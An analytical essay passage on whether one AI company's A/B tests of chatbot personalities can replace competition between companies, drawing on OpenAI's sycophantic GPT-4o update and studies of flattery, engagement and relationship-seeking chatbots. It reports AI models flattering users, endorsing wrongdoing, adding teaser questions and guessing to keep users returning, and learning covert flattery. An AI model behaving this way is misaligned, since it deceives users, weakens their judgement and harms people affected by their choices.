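OpenAI's most important promise was to treat personality problems, along with others such as deception, as grounds to block a launch. It said it would do this based on human judgement alone, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to give hands-on testing more weight.

Of OpenAI's promises, testing for sycophancy has the clearest evidence behind it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with the model that replaced GPT-4o in August, reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages that could draw out a sycophantic answer. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI also checked a random sample of answers from early A/B tests with real users. Sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among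 free users and 75% among paying users. A company can therefore add a missing measure to an A/B test once it knows what to look for.

But the improvement may be smaller than it looks. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and the card doesn't make clear how much that scoring differed from the scoring in its tests. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that subtler flattery is a large improvement for now, but argues that training against the obvious kind teaches a model to flatter people without their noticing. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, had already told Goldman during the April episode that telling a model not to be sycophantic might teach it not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious".

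OpenAI has since added tests for related problems. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, introduced evaluations of emotional reliance, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes long simulated conversations in which an artificial user responds to what the model writes. These conversations are meant to reveal faults that emerge only over many exchanges, so they partly address the problem of short exposure.

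Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI now blocks launches over personality, because a blocked launch usually leaves no public trace. In June 2025 the company withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. OpenAI made that correction without a public outcry, but it wasn't about personality. In March 2026, OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…", so a habit that tempts people to send one more message had evidently reached users again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes blocking evaluations, which the model had to pass before staff could use it widely, but OpenAI introduced these as part of its safeguards for a model with dangerous hacking abilities.

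The record on the other promises is mixed.

| Promise in April and May 2025 | What is known by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Let volunteers try some updates before launch | Nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on GPT-5.5, but on real use cases in general |
| Announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations | Notes for a voice update in June 2025 listed limitations; notes for small changes of style between January and May 2026 listed none |
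| Give more weight to long-term satisfaction | OpenAI says it adjusted training so that user feedback would not become too powerful, but has published no weights |
| Let users choose among several personalities | Users can choose styles such as "candid" or "quirky" and adjust warmth and emoji use |
| Seek broader, "democratic" feedback on default behaviour | A revision of the Model Spec in September 2025 included changes based on public input |

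In July 2025 Georgetown Law observed that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and hadn't arranged for anyone to verify them independently. Most of the evidence since then also comes from OpenAI. One exception is a comparison by psychiatrists at Stanford and Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, who found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

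### Two readings of the episode

The case looks bad for internal testing when judged by how the fault came to light. OpenAI had a rule against flattery, staff who disliked HH and an A/B test on real users, but it still released HH. People outside the company then exposed the fault within a weekend by sharing screenshots, after the launch process had failed to catch it. This counts against two premises of the substitution claim. The selection premise fails because the company's signals favoured a personality that its own rules prohibited, and the judgement premise fails because managers set aside the concerns of staff who had noticed the problem.

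However, the strangers were mostly OpenAI's own customers. Neither OpenAI nor the *Times* suggests that a competitor's model exposed the fault, or that OpenAI acted because users were leaving. A company with no competitors could have received the same complaints if people were free to publish them. So this reading supports the value of outside criticism more than the value of diversity between companies.

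Public complaints also work best against obvious faults. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, told his followers that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". He expected AI to get better at it. GG was closer to that more skilled kind of sycophant, since OpenAI could restore it and present it as the solution.

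The same facts look better for OpenAI if one focuses on the correction. Its testers sensed the problem before launch, its managers admitted the mistake on the third day after the launch began, and every user was due to have the old version back by the fifth. OpenAI then publicly explained how its checks had failed, in an account that Lambert expects people to cite as one of the best descriptions of how such decisions happen. ChatGPT also kept growing, from 500 million weekly users that spring to more than 800 million by the autumn. On this view, the judgement premise still holds, because what matters is whether a company corrects its errors, and the exit premise looks less demanding, because users got rid of HH without switching to another company.

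This second reading is right that the rollback was fast, but it treats the problem as solved once HH was gone. OpenAI withdrew HH within days, but took until August to replace the remaining version, which was still sycophantic. The growth in users also does little to support this reading. If people kept arriving while the default model was too agreeable, the market gave OpenAI little reason to fix it. ChatGPT did miss the company's target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), but nothing connects the shortfall to flattery. When GPT-5 arrived with a less effusive manner, many users complained that it was cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

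The premise that the tested versions varied enough hasn't been confirmed, because OpenAI hasn't described the ones that lost to HH. One of them may have been more candid but brought slightly fewer users back each day. In that case, OpenAI had already built a better personality and rejected it because of the test. If all the versions flattered users about as much as HH did, OpenAI would have chosen poorly even if it had interpreted the results perfectly.

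A single highly visible failure also can't show how often internal tests choose well, because good choices don't prompt investigations and subtle failures may not either. ChatGPT had competitors throughout. Turley recalled thinking that his team had to solve the problem "frickin' quickly", but the episode doesn't show how quickly it would have moved if users had had no alternative.

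## Whether approval and return visits show that a personality is good for users

HH did well on ratings and return visits in OpenAI's A/B test, but OpenAI withdrew it within days. That could be bad luck, and a company can tolerate an occasional failure like this if approval and return visits usually track what is good for users. The selection premise would then still hold. But it fails if these measures stop tracking what is good for users once a company uses them to choose a personality, which is the case that matters most.

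### How a good measure goes wrong

Suppose a chatbot's answers contain some amount of help, h, and some amount of flattery, f. Users like both, and a unit of flattery pleases them twice as much as a unit of help:

approval = h + 2f.

But flattery leaves them with a worse picture of their own work or conduct:

benefit = h − f.

The company can see only approval, and it keeps the variant that gets the most.

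| Variant | Help | Flattery | Approval | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Flattering | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| More flattering | 3 | 4 | 11 | −1 |

The plain variant scores 5 on both approval and benefit, so the company has no reason to distrust approval as a measure. The flattering variant then wins the test with an approval score of 8, although its benefit to users is only 2. If engineers make the same trade again in the next version, approval rises to 11 and benefit falls to −1, which means users would be better off without the chatbot.

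Approval can still be a useful guide if the variants differ mostly in how much they help. Suppose help and flattery vary independently across a company's variants, with variances σ_h² and σ_f². The covariance of approval and benefit is then

σ_h² − 2σ_f².

If help has three times the spread of flattery across the variants, the correlation between approval and benefit is about 0.61, so the variants that users approve of more tend to be better for them. If the two have the same spread, the correlation is about −0.32, and the company would do better to pick a variant at random than to pick the one with the most approval. So approval may work well for choosing between a strong model and a weak one, but badly for choosing between two personalities of the same model, which differ mainly in manner.

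Search engineers faced a similar problem years before chatbots. Harry Shum, who led research and development at Microsoft's search engine, wrote in his introduction to Craswell and Radlinski's *Experimentation and Continuous Improvement at Bing* that no perfect measure of user satisfaction exists, so engineers use substitutes. He added that once a machine learning system is powerful enough, the choice of substitute strongly influences what it returns. A more powerful system is better able to find results that score well on the substitute without satisfying users.

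### Selection without training

A company can push its chatbot towards keeping users even if it never trains a model on retention. Almost every change to a language model has side effects. For example, a line added to the system prompt for a rare situation can alter how the model responds to every message. The company A/B tests each update before releasing it to everyone, often with retention among its main measures, because retention is easier to record than whether people got what they came for, and more closely tied to revenue. Updates that happen to bring people back pass the test, whatever the reason, so repeated testing can select for side effects that keep users.

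In a simple model, each update is equally likely to raise or lower the chatbot's usefulness by one point and, independently, its clinginess by one point. Retention depends on the sum of the two, so only updates that raise both increase it. If the company releases only those updates, it will release about 25 of the first 100 proposed. The chatbot will then be about 25 points more useful and 25 points clingier, although no engineer wanted it to be clingy. If the company had measured usefulness directly, it would have released about 50 updates, making the chatbot about 50 points more useful and, on average, no clingier.

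Clinginess can take forms that nobody reviewing a single update would flag as a fault. A model might end each answer with a tempting question, or guess instead of saying that it doesn't know, so that the user has no reason to try a competitor's model.

It is unclear how much selection by A/B test has shaped real chatbots. Using a test to decide whether to release an update shapes a model far less than training does, and many side effects are too small for a test to detect, so chance decides whether they get through. Training on thumbs and hearts has probably had more influence so far. But the effects of selection add up over many updates, and OpenAI seems to want more A/B testing, since it bought Statsig, which makes software for it, in September 2025. A company could promise not to train on retention and still select for it with A/B tests.

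### Worse search results that looked better

Searches and revenue can rise for a while when a search engine's results get worse. This happened at Bing when a bug in an experiment gave some users very poor results. In a 2012 paper, Kohavi and colleagues report that distinct searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People searched again and clicked on more advertisements, which looked good by comparison. Bing's executives used both searches and revenue to judge the company's progress. Kohavi and colleagues remark that if such short-term figures matched Bing's long-term goals, "we would intentionally degrade quality".

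They explain the puzzle by splitting the number of searches into three parts:

searches = users × (sessions / user) × (searches / session).

The total number of searches in an A/B test is the number of users times sessions per user times searches per session. The company decides how many users take part, so that number can't show whether a change is good. A good change should raise sessions per user and lower searches per session, provided people still find what they want. Suppose each person normally has ten sessions a month and searches twice per session, for a total of 20 searches. If worse results make them search 2.2 times per session, the total rises to 22. If they later become fed up and have only eight sessions a month, it falls to 17.6, but by then the test is over.

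Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its main measure, reasoning that "satisfied users will come more". This counts return visits, much like the measure on which HH did so well. The measure suits a search engine because people mostly visit to get something done and leave. It probably also suits a chatbot when people use it to fix code or translate letters. Someone who talks to a chatbot for company has no such task to finish, and may come back because the last conversation helped or because it didn't.

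The remedy also depends on competition. Kohavi and colleagues expect users of a worse search engine to move to competitors over time, which would make the number of sessions fall. If Bing had been the only search engine, people who needed one would have kept coming back to it, and the company would have learned much less from the measure. An A/B test inside one company may therefore depend on competitors for some of its accuracy.

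### What flattering advice does to people

The example with help and flattery depended on the assumptions that people like flattery and that it harms them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, took the user's side. For each set of prompts, they calculated the share of clear verdicts that endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

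| Prompts | Number | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Posts by people whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature | 6,560 | – | 47% |

The zero in the second row reflects how the researchers chose the posts. According to the paper's summary, models affirmed users 49% more often than people did, but this understates the gap. On requests for advice, the models' rate was more than double the human rate. The Decoder reports that the models ranged from 38 to 55 percentage points above people. Endorsing a user's plan isn't always flattery, since many plans are fine, but it is harder to excuse when many strangers have agreed that the user behaved badly.

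The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had sided against the person who posted it, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a randomly assigned model that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved. The endorsing model agreed with users about as often as leading commercial chatbots do.

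After discussing a real conflict, people who had talked to the endorsing model differed from the others on measures scored from 1 to 7.

| Participants' answers | Difference |
|---|---|
| I was in the right | +1.03 |
| I am willing to repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| The answers were of high quality | +0.46 |
| The model is capable | +0.43 |
| The model has integrity | +0.45 |
| I would use this model again | +0.61 |

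A company that compared these two models on ratings and expected return visits would choose the flattering one, and its data would not show that users had become less willing to make up with a friend or relative. The effects on people's judgement were larger in the imagined disputes, where flattery raised their sense of being right by 43% and 62% and lowered their willingness to make amends by 21% and 28%. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received the critical answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the flattering one.

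In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote the same verdicts in either a warm, human style or a neutral, mechanical one. They found no significant difference in how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. A company that makes its chatbot sound less warm may therefore leave the harmful part of the chatbot's personality unchanged.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference may come from people disliking being scolded, and a more tactful critical model might have scored higher. The figure for return visits also records only what people said they intended to do after one conversation. There is less evidence about what people actually do. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, cites work by Moore and colleagues in which chatbots' endorsement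 of delusions was correlated with longer conversations. This doesn't show that endorsement prolongs conversations, since someone who is delusional may both talk for longer and draw more endorsement from the chatbot.

### A faulty method or a faulty measure

Cheng and colleagues' experiments were effectively A/B tests, and they revealed the harm of flattery because the researchers asked about apologies as well as ratings. So random assignment wasn't the problem with HH, and a defender of the substitution claim can reasonably say that companies should keep the method and choose better measures. Two trials, each lasting a month, show how much better measures would help.

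*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers assigned 981 people to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with it. They found no significant effect of either assignment on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. However, people who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever group they were in.

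The missing effects may be real but small. With n people per group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of

2.8 × √(2/n)

standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical spread between people. If the researchers split participants evenly among the three modes, each group had 327 people, and the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more. (Adjusting for how people felt at the start would improve on this.) The result for heavy use is hard to interpret for a different reason. Nobody assigned people to use the chatbot more, and lonely people may simply have more time for it or more need of it. Still, a company that counts heavy use as success would be counting the people who were doing worst, whether or not the chatbot was the cause.

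### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial that varied personality itself. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, made five variants of a Llama model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with relationship-seeking, multiplied it by a number λ between −1 and 1, and added the result to that activity. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. Users can't talk the model out of a change like this as easily as out of a written instruction.

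The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one variant, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether each participant discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the model could draw on their earlier conversations. A third of the participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose products like ChatGPT.

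On the first day, participants rated the relationship-seeking variants about 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the gap was only 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking variants fell by 0.17 points per conversation while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19. At that rate, the gap would still have been almost 8 points after ten conversations, so a typical two-week A/B test would still have found the relationship-seeking variants more engaging. If the trend had continued, the gap would have closed after about twelve more conversations, though nobody tested that.

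Other measures would have led a company to different conclusions.

| Measure | Relationship-seeking variants compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| Engaging, average over the month | +7.4 points |
| Helpful, average over the month | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
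| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10) |

Participants' ratings of helpfulness hardly changed during the month. If a company had asked people whether the chatbot was helpful, rather than whether they liked it, the two kinds of variant would have tied on both the first day and the last. This is encouraging, because helpfulness ratings are easy to collect and seem not to depend much on how charming the chatbot is.

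Sadness at parting from the AI grew over the month for everyone, and faster with the relationship-seeking variants, but the feeling that the AI understood them declined. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation between liking something and wanting it, a pattern familiar from addiction research. They classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that one more person fell into this group for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking variant instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and one more for every 11 among people who also discussed personal matters. The classification is based on trends in questionnaire answers and isn't a diagnosis of addiction.

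This trial is the most direct evidence against using return visits to measure benefit. A variant can leave people sadder to part with it and more interested in AI companions without improving their emotional or social health. But the trial required a conversation every weekday, so it couldn't measure whether people would have returned by choice. It also found no harm to health from relationship-seeking itself. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations, but this was a difference between conversation topics rather than model personalities.

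Engagement and attachment peaked at about λ = 0.5 and fell at λ = 1, where the model's claims of feelings and life experience seem to have put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had been rising by about a point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model corresponded to λ = 0.28. If companies keep choosing the variants that people find most engaging, their models would probably move towards the peak and stop there, so users would avoid the most extreme personalities but still get the most habit-forming ones.

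A large AI company could run such trials itself. It would need about 6,300 people per variant, by the formula above, to detect a difference in wellbeing of 0.05 standard deviations. That is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. So the selection premise fails for ratings, engagement and retention as companies commonly use them, but A/B tests don't have to rely on those measures. The harder problems are that such a trial takes at least a month, people must fill in questionnaires, and someone has to decide which outcomes count. For example, a company that measured loneliness but not apologies would miss the effect that Cheng and colleagues found.

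### Counting flattery among real users

A cheaper option is to count how often a known fault appears in users' conversations. OpenAI did this for sycophancy when it compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in early A/B tests. This avoids the weakness of thumbs ratings, which score an answer by whether the user liked it.

The published figures don't show how common flattery was at the start. The 69% fall among free users could be a drop from 10% of answers to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%. OpenAI called the measurement preliminary and acknowledged that emotional dependence is particularly hard to measure, partly because it seems to be rare. A random sample big enough to estimate a common problem may contain almost no cases of a rare one.

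OpenAI has since measured more kinds of behaviour. It worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model, and reported 65–80% fewer answers that fell short of its standards for sensitive conversations. For GPT-5.5, according to its system card, OpenAI estimated how often the model produces prohibited content, using a sample that resembles real traffic with users' identities removed. It had done the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking. This method would also work for measuring flattery.

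All of these figures measure what the model writes, not how it affects the reader. If flattery does the harm that Cheng and colleagues found, a sycophancy rate is a better proxy for users' well-being than a thumbs-up rate. But in Kirk and colleagues' trial, large changes in a model's warmth had no detectable effect on people's health after a month, which is a reason for caution about such proxies. To find out whether fewer flattering answers leave users better off, a company would have to measure both flattery and well-being in the same test.

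### Whether users are the best judges

A company that overrules its users' ratings for their own good can sound condescending, and it may just be imposing its own taste. Adults choose their friends, films and newspapers without a psychologist's approval. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, many users missed the older model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* pointed out that people with no AI-related delusions can still form strong bonds with a model, and urged companies to give users at least several months to move to another one. A wellbeing score that gave no weight to those bonds would have left out something these users valued.

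Researchers' measures also contain value judgements. Cheng and colleagues treat willingness to make amends as good, which is reasonable when many strangers have judged someone to be at fault. But nobody had judged who was at fault in the real conflicts in their third experiment, and some participants may have been right not to make amends. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking variants slightly improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, although this benefit shrank during the month. Ten pleasant minutes have some value even if a questionnaire four weeks later shows no effect.

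Flattery distorts the judgement that the objection asks companies to trust. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the flattering models as "objective," "fair" or "honest". The flattering answers were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A company can respect a user's choice of a model they know is flattering them, but a user who thinks that model is an impartial adviser has made a mistake, and would probably make it again when choosing between companies.

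Users' judgements also change over time. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who used a warm model found it less engaging as the weeks went by, while those who used a cold one found it more engaging. A company that wants to respect users' judgement must still choose between their earlier and later views, though the later ones draw on more experience. What users want may also depend on what they have been using, since people who felt sadder about parting with the AI were more interested in AI companions afterwards. A company that gives users what they want may therefore be responding partly to demand that its own product created.

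Returning to a chatbot also doesn't mean that a user thinks they should, since people return to things they regret. A count of visits doesn't distinguish grateful users from reluctant ones. The objection is therefore a good reason to ask users more careful questions, such as whether the chatbot has helped them over the past month and whether they are glad of the time they spent with it. It does little to justify relying on thumbs ratings, which capture only what users think in the moment, or visit counts, which don't capture what they think at all.

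Even a perfectly informed user can judge a conversation only from their own side, and other people affected by it don't get to rate it. If a chatbot persuades someone that a quarrel with their sister was entirely her fault, for example, the sister may not get an apology she would otherwise have received.

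## How much variety one company's tests contain

Even if a company measures accurately how its chatbot affects people, its A/B tests can replace diversity between companies only if the variants cover the range that independent companies would try. That is doubtful because variants from one company usually have a lot in common.

The variants a company tests nearly always start from the same base model, the model it has before post-training begins, since training another one is very expensive. They follow the same written rules of behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Much of the data for adjusting them comes from people who already use the product, so those who disliked its manner and left have little influence. The same managers decide which variants to build. The company is also liable for all of them, so a personality that its lawyers consider too risky for the main product probably won't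 get into a small test either.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Meta developed the language model behind its AI characters. People can create these characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A single model generates every character's replies, and Meta made 15 versions of it between January 2024 and April 2025. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and Meta deployed the other eight afterwards.

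The goal was engagement. The team couldn't calculate how a change to the model would affect engagement, so they compared their task to climbing a mountain whose shape nobody knows. For each new version, they went through roughly the same steps:

1. Engineers collected recent conversations with the current version and removed near-duplicates.
2. Annotators picked the more engaging of two answers, and reward models learned to predict their choices. Smaller models predicted whether a user would carry on chatting or give a thumbs up.
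3. Existing models wrote several answers to each prompt from the logs. Engineers kept the answers with the highest scores and trained the next version on them, starting again from Meta's Llama 3.1.
4. Reinforcement learning raised the scores further, with a penalty for drifting too far from earlier stages of training.
5. A seven-day A/B test compared the new version with the one already in use, usually with 10% of traffic for each.

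The A/B tests measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is how regularly the average user engaged during the week, and depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. Seven of the eight deployed versions beat the baseline on both measures, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Nie and colleagues single out three versions.

| Version | Breadth | Depth |
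|---|---|---|
| V11 | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

Since each version built on the one before, small gains could add up. If the gains from V11 and V14 carried over in full, those two versions alone would have increased depth by about 31% (1.182 × 1.112 ≈ 1.31).

Seven of Meta's eight versions succeeded, which is a high rate given that most ideas tested at Microsoft don't help. This is partly because Meta's versions had already passed many checks before deployment. But a company that is nearly always right about its next version probably isn't trying many things it is unsure about.

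The team took a bigger step with V12. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored V12's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On conversations from internal testers, it scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. The team concluded that training had led V12 to produce answers the reward model couldn't score reliably. They now aim for the reward model to score a new version higher than the previous one less than 65% of the time, and ideally about 60%.

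This is sensible engineering, but it keeps the search near the current personality. The team distrusts a version that looks much better than the current one and has no reason to deploy one that looks worse. A personality unlike anything in the logs could easily fall into either group, because the reward model wasn't trained to judge it.

### Why small steps seldom lead far

Suppose a chatbot's value to users depends only on how blunt it is, on a scale from 0 to 6.

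| Bluntness | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to users | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

In this example, a half-blunt chatbot is the worst, perhaps because it is too cool to comfort users and too polite to tell them their plan is bad. A company that starts at 0 moves to 1, finds that 2 is worse, and stops. The best personality is at 6, but to get there in single steps, the company would have to accept three versions in a row that are worse than the one at 1. A competitor that happened to start at 4 would reach 6 in two steps, both improvements.

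Real personalities have many traits, so there may be a way around the valley. Nie and colleagues assume only that the terrain is reasonably smooth. A company can also jump to 6 by deliberately building a blunt variant, but someone at the company has to want to build it. A variant that people take time to like, such as the colder chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial, is also at a disadvantage in a seven-day test.

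Meta's search did widen the choice of personalities in another way, because the model got better at playing the characters that users write. Its rate of following instructions rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, so someone who asks for a grumpy character is now more likely to get one.

It isn't clear how much real variety such characters add. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, descriptions of 1,144 people and had it fill in a personality questionnaire as each of them. The answers fell into separate clumps, whereas those of 2,058 real people spread out smoothly. But questionnaires are weak evidence about chatbots. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models a 300-item questionnaire designed for language models. Models answer such questionnaires consistently, but their answers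 didn't predict how they behaved.

### Many variants against a few companies

A company can make up for similar variants by testing more of them. Whether that is enough depends on how much companies differ from one another. Suppose that a personality's value to users is the sum of a company effect, which all of one company's variants share, and a variant effect, which is particular to each. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and their standard deviations are σ_c and σ_v. If a company builds n variants and can tell which is best, the winner is worth on average

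σ_v × m_n,

where m_n is the expected value of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.16 for five draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The company effect doesn't appear because it averages zero. A particular company may be better or worse than that, but testing more variants can't change it.

If k companies release one variant each, the best of them is worth on average

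√(σ_c² + σ_v²) × m_k.

The table compares one company with five for a large and a small company effect.

| σ_c | σ_v | One company, 10 variants | One company, 100 variants | Five companies, one variant each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 0.68 |

When companies differ a lot, a hundred variants inside one company are worth slightly less than five companies that each make a single attempt. The company would need about 130 variants to match them, because the expected best result improves very slowly as variants are added. When companies differ little, ten variants are enough to beat the five companies.

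More generally, one company with n variants beats k companies with one variant each when

σ_c / σ_v < √[(m_n / m_k)² − 1].

Against five companies, the limit is about 0.87 for ten variants and 1.91 for a hundred.

This comparison favors the single company, because real rivals run tests too. If five companies each test 20 of the hundred variants, the best result is worth about 2.1 when σ_c is 1 and about 1.4 when σ_c is 0.3. Both are higher than the 1.25 that one company gets from testing all hundred. But the model leaves out the cost of running five companies, and it assumes users find the best company as reliably as a company finds its best variant.

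It also assumes that companies can measure value perfectly. If a company's score has a correlation of 0.61 with true value, as approval did in the more favourable version of the help-and-flattery example, the hundred variants are worth 0.77 instead of 1.25. But if users choose between companies by the same misleading impressions, the value of competition between them falls by the same proportion.

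A less realistic assumption is that each personality is equally good for everyone. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) compared the overall ranking of models on LM Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, with separate rankings based on the votes of 115 active users. For 80 of them, the correlation with the overall ranking was below 0.5, and for several it was slightly negative. Some of that disagreement must be noise, since one person can compare only a limited number of answers. Still, the variant that is best on average may be a poor choice for many people.

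### How different companies' models are

A study of personality traits allows a rough estimate of how far companies differ, which is one of the model's inputs. In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) tested models from nine developers on 144 traits, such as "structured", "poetic" and "sycophantic". They gave a model two traits at a time and told it to adopt one without saying which. Another model then read the answer and judged which trait it showed. After 10,256 rounds per model, the researchers could rank all the traits by how strongly each model favoured them.

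The nine rankings were similar. The correlation between two developers' models averaged 0.763, where 1 means identical rankings, and ranged from 0.636 to 0.906. Systematic and analytical traits ranked high for every model, and the rankings differed mostly on style, such as how poetic or playful to be.

Krishna and colleagues also compared two models from one company, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 resembled Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 (correlation 0.906) more closely than it resembled GPT-4o (0.831). "Poetic" fell from 29th in GPT-4o's ranking to 124th in GPT-5.1's. The researchers think it highly likely that the two OpenAI models share a base model. If they do, a company can change a model's personality considerably without changing the base model.

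These correlations can be turned into an estimate of σ_c / σ_v. The average squared difference between two rankings is proportional to 1 minus their correlation. In the variance model, two variants of one company have an expected squared difference of 2σ_v², and two from different companies have one of 2(σ_c² + σ_v²). So

σ_c² / σ_v² ≈ (1 − 0.763) / (1 − 0.831) − 1 ≈ 0.40,

which makes σ_c about 0.63 times σ_v. That is below the limit of 0.87, so ten variants as different as GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 would be worth more than five companies with one variant each.

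However, OpenAI released those two models more than a year apart, and the variants in a single A/B test are usually much closer. If the variants correlated at 0.95, σ_c would be about 1.9 times σ_v, and the company would need roughly a hundred variants to match the five companies. To replace the variety its rivals provide, a company would therefore have to test personalities as far apart as GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, and few companies have a reason to put such different models into one test. The estimate is crude because it relies on one pair of models from one company and treats differences in style as differences in value.

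Answers to simple questions also suggest that the company effect is small. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories, or just to pick a word, and repeated each request eight times. When asked for a tree, the models said "oak" 95% of the time. Parikh scored how unusual each model's answers were among all the others' in bits, where one more bit means that the answers were half as likely. Models from the leading American companies averaged 1.54 bits and Chinese models averaged 1.59. The gap was larger between two Claude models of the same generation, Fable 5 at 1.76 and Sonnet 5 at 1.19, so Fable 5's answers were about a third less likely than Sonnet 5's.

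Two companies' models can have the same average score and still give different unusual answers. Parikh found that models from one family share specific rare answers more often than chance would explain, but he could see this only when he pooled whole families. The company seems to have a real but weak effect on such answers.

The best-known evidence that models are alike comes from longer answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. The maximum score is 1, and answers to unrelated requests score about 0.1 to 0.2. Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models the average was 0.71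 to 0.82, so switching models added only a little variety.

These numbers exaggerate the similarity. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that any two answers to the same request will share a topic and vocabulary. Using answers that Jiang's team had collected, they found that even answers with clearly different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, close to the bottom of the range for answers from different models. But pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remained.

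Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models compared it to a river in 80.5% of 750 answers. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, so the models may be repeating a human habit. Neither team measured how much people's answers to the same requests vary. Parikh had a comparison with people for 20 of his categories, and in 18 of them the models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

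A company can easily make its variants sound more different by changing their instructions. When Schaeffer and colleagues told each model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, its answers varied along about 66% more dimensions. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Variants that differ only in their instructions may therefore differ more in wording than in ideas.

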